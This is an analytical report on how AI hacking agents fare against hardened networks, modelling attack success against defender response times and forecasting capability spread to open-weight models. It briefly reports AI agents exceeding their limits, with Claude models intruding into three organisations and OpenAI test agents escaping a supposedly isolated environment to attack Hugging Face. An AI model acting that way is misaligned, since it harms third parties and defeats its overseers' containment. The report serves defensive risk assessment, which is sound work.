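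The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reports that none of the exploited weaknesses was new, that the activity was noisy, and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker didn't already have. This is strong evidence that ordinary hardening would have stopped the attacks the NCSC studied. It is also consistent with the summer's accidents, in which much stronger models also relied mostly on neglected basic security. It is not direct evidence about the Commission, which is outside the NCSC's responsibility.

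A rise in AI-assisted attacks also does not necessarily mean more attacks in total, since some attackers may have replaced their old tools with AI tools. That switch would still give defenders less time to respond.

### How much the ordinary standard covers

Set against the requirements of Cyber Essentials, the cases divide unevenly.

| Target | What let the attackers in | Would the standard have required a remedy? |
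|---|---|---|
| University network | Outdated software, default and weak passwords | Yes |
| AISI's research platform | A mistake in separating users | Only through its general rule of limited access |
| Anthropic's business systems | Flaws in suppliers' software | Only where a fix existed |
| OpenAI's test environment | A zero-day in a supplier's product | No |
| Three organisations that Claude models entered | Weak passwords, exposed services | Yes |

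The standard covers the most common weaknesses. It helps less with undiscovered flaws in suppliers' products and mistakes in an organisation's own design. The openings at the three targets that specialise in AI were of these two kinds. Such organisations probably get the basics right more often, which leaves attackers only the rarer weaknesses.

Insurance figures suggest that organisations lose less money if they meet Cyber Essentials, a standard for basic security. The British government has promoted the standard with the statistic that certified organisations make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. That figure was in use by 2024, before agents could carry an attack through a company network.

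The comparison is also between different kinds of firm, because firms choose whether to get certified. Suppose 100 in every 10,000 uncertified firms make a claim, compared with 8 in every 10,000 certified firms, which is 92% fewer. If the certified firms are more careful and would have made only 50 claims per 10,000 without the scheme, it prevents 84% of their claims. If they would have made only 10, it prevents 20%. The true effect is probably between zero and 92%, and the mechanism is plausible enough to rule out the bottom of that range.

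Agents could erase much of the benefit without changing the percentage. If they made attacks ten times as frequent, with the same chance of success per attack, the certified firms in this example would make 80 claims per 10,000, nearly as many as uncertified firms made before. Certified firms may also lose part of their old advantage. An attacker who can try only a few firms prefers poorly protected ones, so even modest security can divert attacks to other firms. An attacker whose agent can easily try every firm in the country has less reason to skip any of them.

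### Why public cases mislead

The public learns of an incident only if someone notices it and the attacker has done enough to make it worth reporting. Both conditions distort the picture of how well hardening works.

Reports about victims alone don't show how often agents breach well-kept networks. Suppose agents attack 1,000 organisations, of which 800 have neglected the basics and 200 have not, and succeed against 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. The victims would include 240 organisations that neglected the basics and 20 that did not. Readers who saw only this twelve-to-one ratio might conclude that the basics are enough, even though the agents breached one in ten of the well-kept networks. The NCSC's statement that best practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen is compatible with a failure rate of that size. To estimate the actual rate, investigators would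 need to know how many well-kept networks the agents attacked without success, but those organisations seldom have anything to report.

The finding that agents are noisy has a similar problem, because investigators can describe only the intruders they find. If half of all attackers are noisy, and defenders notice 80% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones, then 89% of the attackers they notice are noisy. The frameworks the NCSC examined are cheap and popular, so they may well be typical of what criminals use today, but a state with a stealthier agent would not appear in the sample.

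Competent victims are also more likely to detect an intrusion. Hugging Face caught its intruder and published an account within days, whereas a company with no monitoring might never have known. The public record may therefore be biased towards weak targets, because agents enter them more easily, but also against them, because they are less likely to notice.

Published results of authorised tests have their own bias. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, gains from publicising a break-in, and Anthropic gains from making it sound minor. A security company has much less reason to publicise a test in which its agents failed to break in.

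Developers' logs avoid part of the problem because they record what the agent did whether or not the victim noticed. Anthropic learned of the three intrusions this way, and at least two of the three victims had missed them. Three intrusions are far too few to give a rate. Even if organisations noticed such an intrusion 78% of the time, there would be a 5% chance that two in a row would miss it. The runs also give no evidence about how well-kept networks fare, since the agents entered whichever systems were open to them.

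## What the measured times imply when put into the models

Public cases can't show how often a well-kept network would fall, but applying the race formula to Zero Energy's results gives a rough estimate. The formula uses the attacker's mean time, but Constantin reports medians of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If the times are exponentially distributed, the median is 0.693 times the mean, so the means are 22.2 and 61.5 hours.

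The table shows the chance that the agent reaches its goal before the defenders evict it, for three illustrative response times.

| Mean response time | GPT-6.2 Astra finishes first | GPT-6 Astra finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 15% | 6% |
| 24 hours | 52% | 28% |
| 10 days | 92% | 80% |

GPT-6 Astra takes nearly three times as long as its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but still finishes before a ten-day response four times in five. Hardening that slowed GPT-6.2 Astra to the same pace would therefore do little to help an organisation that takes ten days to respond.

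### How long organisations take to respond

Mandiant, Google's incident investigation business, reports in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in the attacks it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. If those times are exponential, the mean is about 20 days, and the formula gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 96% chance and GPT-6 Astra 89%. The true chances would be slightly higher, because the 14 days don't include the time needed to remove the intruder.

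IBM's figures are longer still. It surveyed 602 organisations that had suffered an incident between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. They took a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. At that pace either model would win about 99% of the time.

Both samples probably make defenders look slower than they are, because a firm that isolates an infected laptop within ten minutes has little reason to call in investigators. Some long stays also reflect the attacker's plans. In 14% of Mandiant's cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, usually a sign that they had finished. Spies, whose median stay was 122 days, try to stay hidden, whereas the agents the NCSC has studied are noisy. Even so, an organisation that has done only what Cyber Essentials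 requires, and has nobody watching its network, is much closer to the ten-day row than to the four-hour one.

*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes how human testers from the American cybersecurity agency CISA tricked staff at two organisations into giving them access to workstations. The water organisation's security team isolated the three affected machines in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The government organisation's security team received alerts, but thousands of false alarms obscured them and nobody acted.

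A mean response time of 11 minutes would give GPT-6.2 Astra less than a 1% chance of success. But the water organisation responded that quickly only at the first stage. To continue the test, its staff gave CISA's team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the break-in. The testers then reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources before defenders caught them at the edge of the industrial network. A firm that measures only how quickly it isolates laptops may badly overestimate how well it would do against an intruder who gets past them.

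### How the odds move

The exponential assumption predicts more very quick attacks than AISI saw. With a mean of 22.2 hours, the fastest of twelve runs should take less than two hours on average, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Under this assumption, the chance that all twelve would take at least that long is 6%. A model with three equal stages, the same median and a mean of 17.3 hours fits better, since it gives a 44% chance of the same result.

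The next table compares the two versions for GPT-6.2 Astra against defenders who need four hours on average. The eight-hour gap, the miss rate and the one-in-ten chance of entry are invented.

| What changes | One stage | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 7% |
| The alarm sounds eight hours into the attack, and the four hours start then | 41% | 34% |
| Defenders miss one intrusion in ten, and take ten days on average to deal with it | 23% | 16% |
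| The agent has to break in from outside, which works one time in ten | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| The agent makes five attempts from inside | 56% | 30% |
| The agent makes fifty attempts from outside | 54% | 29% |

Extra stages again help mainly quick defenders. Against a 24-hour response, both versions give 52%. Consistency also helps defenders, because a team that averages four hours sometimes takes ten. A team that always evicted the intruder within four hours, including at weekends, would have beaten all twelve of AISI's runs.

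An eight-hour wait for the alarm raises the agent's chance of success more than any other change to a single attempt in the table. By then, on the three-stage version, about one attack in six is already over and many of the rest are in their last stage. If defenders overlook one intrusion in ten, the agent keeps roughly a 9% chance of success however quickly they handle the other nine. Those misses raise the mean response time to nearly 28 hours, and putting that mean into the simple formula would give 55% instead of the correct 23%. IBM's mean of 247 days may exaggerate the typical organisation's risk in the same way, if a few very long cases pull it up.

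**Entry from outside.** The router error let Zero Energy's agents skip this step, so the table uses an assumed figure for it. Patching can block only some ways in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 32% of Mandiant's cases, by deceptive phone calls in 11% and by phishing emails in 6%. Attackers can also get access from another group. The median time between one group breaking in and handing access to a second group was more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. Among ransomware attacks, 30% began with an earlier compromise. A criminal who gets access this way and then starts an agent skips the one-in-ten step, but probably has to pay for the access or share the proceeds.

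Five attempts from inside the network would cost at most about $840 at the median price, and less if defenders cut some short. The table treats attempts as independent, which probably overstates the agent's chance of success against a single firm whose security team has just evicted it.

How much hardening helps also depends on how quickly defenders respond. If a hardening measure doubles the length of the three-stage attack, the agent's chance of success falls from 7% to 2% against a four-hour response, but only from 93% to 87% against a ten-day response. Even a measure that made the attack ten times as long, about a week on average, would leave the agent with a 52% chance against the ten-day response.

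This makes some of Zero Energy's shortcomings less important than they first appear. Up-to-date patches and the missing Windows protection might have slowed the agents considerably, but an organisation that needs ten days to respond would need the attack to take far more than twice as long. If those measures had closed every route the agents could find, response time would not matter, and the race formula would be the wrong model because it assumes that the attacker always finishes eventually.

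### Risk models adapted to AI attackers

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI model the risk from attackers who use AI. They cover nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success causes. An attacker has to complete every step to succeed, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker completed the one before. The table above uses a two-step version of this calculation, multiplying the chance of entry by the chance of winning from inside.

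The difficult part is estimating how much AI changes each number. For ransomware against small firms, nine security experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates while playing five different experts. They considered the best AI available in October 2025 and a hypothetical system that can do every task in the two benchmarks they used. Their method then draws thousands of samples from the estimates to produce a range for the total risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the method in general form.

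With 2025 AI, the expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They fell for top-level espionage and for ransomware against large firms, but that result is shaky. The simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of already skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which by itself lowered the average. Where Murray and colleagues could compare the two groups, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

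Their comparison of small and large targets is more useful here. In the ransomware model, AI greatly increased the number of successful attacks on small firms but only modestly increased those on large ones. The race formula gives the same pattern if large firms have staff watching at night and small ones don't. This is weak confirmation, since both calculations depend on assumptions about who is well defended. The simulated experts also thought that 2025's AI couldn't meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits against large infrastructure. The Astra models have since built such exploits themselves, so the protection the ransomware model gives large targets is probably its most outdated part.

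The two approaches differ on how much repeated attempts matter. In the SaferAI models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change, because the simulated experts expected the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure to hold attackers back. In the race calculation, five attempts raise a 7% chance of success to 30%. An agent removes much of the labour that used to limit retries, but not the risk of arrest, which matters more to a criminal gang than to a state.

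Murray and colleagues also say they don't model defenders' possible reactions in similar detail, and time isn't one of their four factors. A faster security team can therefore affect the result only if an expert allows for it when estimating a step's chance of success. The race formula includes response time but not how many people attack or how much they steal.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses representative attacks, Mandiant's case data and expert estimates to compare the cost of each phase of an attack. The expensive phases are the bottlenecks, where AI would help an attacker most. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skilled crew spends $6,000 on getting into a company and $4,000 on reaching its data. An agent that does the second part for $168 saves the crew $3,832, but the whole attack still costs $6,168.

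On this reasoning, hardening the boundary helps more than adding another obstacle inside, at least until agents make entry easy too. In the race calculation, however, obstacles inside still help a security team that is quick enough to use the extra time.

### Where the limit lies for four kinds of network

The table below applies to the strongest agents tested, with their safeguards off. An isolated network here means one with no connection to the internet or to any other network an attacker might reach, though someone could still carry in an infected USB drive.

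| Network | What limits the agent | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Unhardened and unwatched | Only a price. The later Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, or roughly $700 per takeover at the price Anthropic indicated. | Strong. Several models have done it, and real attackers have used agents successfully against familiar weaknesses. |
| Hardened but unwatched | A price of a few hundred dollars once the agent is inside, and a delay of unknown length. There was no ceiling for the Astra models, although GPT-5.6 Sol never got through. | Strong that these agents can succeed from inside, with 23 successes in 23 completed runs. Weak for other networks and for entry from outside, because AISI tested one network with old patches and a faulty router. |
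| Hardened with fast response | A delay that usually outlasts the defenders' response. With a four-hour mean, the agent wins about 7% to 15% of attempts from inside. Repeated attempts rule out calling this a ceiling. | Moderate that fast response helps, weak for the exact odds. The percentages are calculated, the experiments with active defenders used much older models, and CISA's testers were human. |
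| Isolated | A ceiling for attacks over the network, for as long as the isolation is real. | Strong as logic, weak for any particular network until somebody checks it. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. |

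## Forecasts of how the limit will move

The limits in that table apply to agents of late 2026, and each recent generation of models has moved them. To estimate how they may move next, researchers have measured how quickly the best models improve and how far open-weight models trail the best ones. The NCSC also publishes intelligence judgements covering the period to 2028.

### Time horizons for cyber tasks

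AISI's main measure of progress is the cyber time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. AISI uses a set of self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single system. It timed experts on more than a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. From a model's results, AISI estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is 16 minutes.

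Fitting an exponential curve to the best models at each date gives the horizon's doubling time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* popularised an estimate of eight months, which AISI had cut to 4.7 months by February 2026. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten security professionals for a separate estimate, which The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures horizons for software work, which overlaps with hacking.

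| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks since late 2024, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024, as AISI calculated it | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

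The small difference between the recent estimates compounds. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 35-fold at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months and 18-fold at Lyptus's 5.7. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend when they arrived in April 2026. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to an eight-hour task takes almost five doublings, which would need about 39 months at the older rate and 23 at the newer one. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its day, so a forecast based on the best models would have been somewhat shorter. Even so, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks that last eight hours or more only seven months after Sonnet 4.5.

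AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. METR's software results provide little evidence either way, since including Mythos Preview shortens their doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months.

AISI's hacking tasks are now too easy to measure the limits of the best models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours. A model that could solve only 80% of eight-hour tasks would solve all six in the set about a quarter of the time, so a perfect score doesn't show how long a task the model could complete. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable. Without that cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

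### From single tasks to hardened networks

If breaking into a network were simply a longer task of the same kind, a hardening measure that doubled the time an expert needs would, on this trend, delay the best models by one doubling period, or 4.7 months. A measure that made the job ten times as long would delay them by about 16 months at that rate, or 27 at the older one. To keep up with the faster rate, a defender would have to make the attack almost six times as long every year.

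That calculation leaves out several things that matter on a real network:

- **Closed routes.** Task length has no value for a goal that an agent cannot reach. If segmentation really removes every route, a longer horizon doesn't help.
- **Defenders.** Nobody interrupts an agent during AISI's tasks. AISI says its evidence does not show how these abilities translate to defended, real-world systems.
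- **Budget.** The median successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap on AISI's single tasks. The capped horizon understates what an attacker with money can do.
- **Reliability.** An attacker who can retry cheaply may be content with a success rate far below 80%.

Leaving out closed routes and defenders makes hardening look weaker than it is, while the other two omissions make it look stronger. The trend is therefore better evidence that protection based on difficulty alone will wear out than of when it will.

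AISI's ranges are a cruder measure, but they cover whole networks. AISI reported the first completion of its weakly defended range, The Last Ones, in April 2026 and the defeat of its hardened range, Zero Energy, eight months later, on 1 December. At 4.7 months per doubling, task length should have grown about 3.3 times, from The Last Ones' 20 expert hours to about 65. Nobody has timed an expert on Zero Energy, so whether the models kept to the trend or beat it cannot be known. The router error also made Zero Energy easier than intended.

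Two dates are weak evidence of a trend, and these two mark unequal results. Mythos Preview finished the weak range in 3 of 10 runs, whereas the Astra models finished the hardened one every time. The gap between the dates would have been shorter if AISI had waited for equally reliable success on The Last Ones. AISI knew the hardened range and the earlier models best, yet it underestimated the next ones. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK's hardest AI hacking test* (2026).

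Agents also improve between launches of new models. AISI's better results for Mythos Preview, including the first completion of Cooling Tower, came from a later version of the same model. A company that reviews its defences only when a developer launches a new model could miss an improvement of that size.

### When open-weight models catch up

Few attackers can use the best models without safeguards, so the limit most organisations will face depends on how quickly the same ability reaches models anyone can download. To estimate the delay, AISI matches each open-weight model with a closed model that performs about as well and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on single tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on cyber ranges, which puts it four to seven months behind. AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months for open-weight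 models released between January and September 2025.

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after publishing it, so the lag is a preparation period that defenders cannot extend.

Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provided a test of whether the gap was still closing. AISI examined it in July with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the range in one of ten runs, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the model's parameters.

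How far Kimi K3 trailed depends on the test. It completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did. Its average progress was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws, it scored 32% with partial credit but never reached the final stage of running its own code. The leading models reached that stage on 20 flaws on average, and even GPT-5.5, from April, had reached it on a few.

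That last result is the best reason to doubt that open-weight models will keep pace. AISI warns that its estimate of their lag does not predict whether they will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and its successors. Zero Energy required original research, and Kimi K3's score of zero on ExploitBench suggests that it was weakest on the hardest technical work. But that score comes from one model tested on 41 flaws in one piece of software.

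If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. With a lag of ten months, the longest AISI measured in 2025, it would do so in September 2027. Both estimates fit the NCSC's expectation, reported by KBY Technologies, that open-weight models will probably reach comparable ability during 2027.

Open-weight models are also cheaper for equivalent work. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. If a future open-weight model could do what GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, the median cost of $168 would fall to about $68 at GLM-5.2's discount and to less than $4 at DeepSeek's. At DeepSeek's discount, attacking ten thousand small firms would cost under $40,000 in model usage instead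 of $1.68 million. These are list prices, and a more capable model may not be as cheap as DeepSeek's, but hardening that only makes attacks more expensive looks like the protection most likely to disappear.

### What the NCSC expects by 2028

The NCSC bases its forecasts on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and published research. It words them using the British intelligence assessment scale, on which "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%, "likely" 55% to 75%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

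| Forecast | Wording | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain | Hard to score, because no public count separates the attacks AI added |
| NCSC, May 2025: AI will make elements of intrusions more effective and efficient, to 2027 | Almost certain | Correct, and events have gone further |
| RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, June 2026, reporting the NCSC: attackers will use AI on known flaws in legacy technology at scale by 2028 | Likely | Open |
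| NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026): AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency | Highly likely | Open, with early signs in its favour |
| The same review: AI will fundamentally change attackers' goals | Unlikely | Open |

In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC predicted the direction of change well. It expected AI to help attackers exploit known flaws, as the attack frameworks of autumn 2026 did. It also warned of a growing divide between organisations that keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that fall behind, which is consistent with the incidents it has since examined.

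But the forecast's headline judgement was about *elements* of an intrusion. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's test agents carried out the whole attack on Hugging Face, and by December agents were crossing a hardened network using methods they had devised themselves. A forecast that something will "almost certainly" become more efficient is also easy to get right, since almost any improvement satisfies it, and it is little help in predicting when an agent will get through a particular kind of defence.

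ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Britain is likely to face such attacks by 2028. The headline of the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, omits "likely", a term that on the official scale leaves a 25% to 45% chance that the forecast is wrong. The warning is based on neglect as much as on AI. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) quotes the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying, "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap."

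Ordinary hardening is supposed to remove known flaws in old equipment, or isolate them where no fix exists. The forecast could therefore come true in full without well-kept networks faring any differently. NCSC's full assessment to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, appeared before AISI published the Zero Energy results.

### What could move the limit back

Defenders are improving too, and several changes could restore some of the protection that better agents remove.

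| Change | How it would limit agents | Why it may be slow |
|---|---|---|
| AI-aided fixing | Leaves fewer flaws to find | Maintainers have to confirm and release each fix, and customers have to install it |
| Isolation | Removes routes altogether | Staff and suppliers need access, and owners have to keep checking that the separation is real |
| Phishing-resistant logins | Make entry harder | Old systems may not support them, and a help desk may still reset an account for an impostor |
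| Faster detection and response | Makes delay worth having | Night staff are expensive, and automated responses can disrupt the business |
| Access controls on models | Keep the strongest agents from most attackers | They lose their value once an open-weight model catches up |

A phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey, relies on a secret that stays on the user's device and works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing useful. The measure is cheap compared with rebuilding a network, but it protects against only some of the ways attackers get in. In Mandiant's cases, attackers got in through software flaws about twice as often as through phishing emails and deceptive calls.

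AI-aided fixing works best where the organisation that finds a weakness can also correct it. When AISI used agents to attack a copy of its own research platform, the weaknesses they found were also in the real one, and AISI's engineers controlled both. A firm that depends on a supplier for fixes has to wait for them.

Defenders will have to respond faster as agents speed up. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor. If the next model made an equal gain, its median run would take about five and a half hours. The three-stage race formula would then give the agent a 28% chance, up from 7%, of beating defenders who need four hours on average, even if the network stayed the same. The defenders would have to cut their average to just under an hour and a half to bring the agent's chance back to 7%. A person who has to wake up, log in and read the alert can hardly do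 that every time, so some response would have to be automatic. The NCSC's Chismon thinks nobody has yet made automatic response safe enough.

Developers' controls can improve quickly because one company can change them for all its customers at once. OpenAI's improved this way between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Such controls give other defenders time, probably months, and their value depends on whether those defenders use it to fix, isolate and replace systems.

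### Results that would settle more

AISI plans to run separate tests of agents that start outside a network and agents that start from a foothold inside it. It has also said it will add active defences to its ranges, and it expects to test other developers' models. These plans cover the largest gaps in the evidence, but small numbers of runs will be much more informative about some questions than others.

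Success from outside would be easier to interpret than failure. A dozen failures could not establish a ceiling, and showing that the true success rate is below 1% would take 299 failures in a row. At the median price of a successful run, 299 runs would cost about $50,000, and failed runs might cost more. A government could afford this, but AISI has so far published about a dozen runs per model.

A test with defenders could check the race formula directly. The two versions of the formula give GPT-6.2 Astra a 7% or 15% chance per attempt against a team that responds in four hours on average, so twelve runs should produce one or two successes. Six or more would be very unlikely under either version, and would show that fast response protects much less than the calculation suggests. No successes would be unsurprising and would not prove a ceiling.

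Rerunning the Astra models on a fully updated Zero Energy with a correctly configured router would test patching and segmentation together. If the agents still got through, there would be very little reason to expect the ordinary standard to stop them. If they failed, testers could restore each weakness separately to see which mattered.

The diffusion forecast can also be tested by when an open-weight model first solves Zero Energy. If one does so before March 2027, the lag will have shrunk below four months. If none has by the end of 2027, the recent jumps will have proved harder to copy than earlier ones, and access controls will have delayed the spread of these capabilities for longer than AISI's figures imply.

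Evidence from real networks will probably come last. An agent-run intrusion into an organisation with current patches, working segmentation and a staffed security team would show that the laboratory results hold in practice. A year without such an intrusion would be encouraging only if investigators knew how many of these organisations had been attacked by agents.
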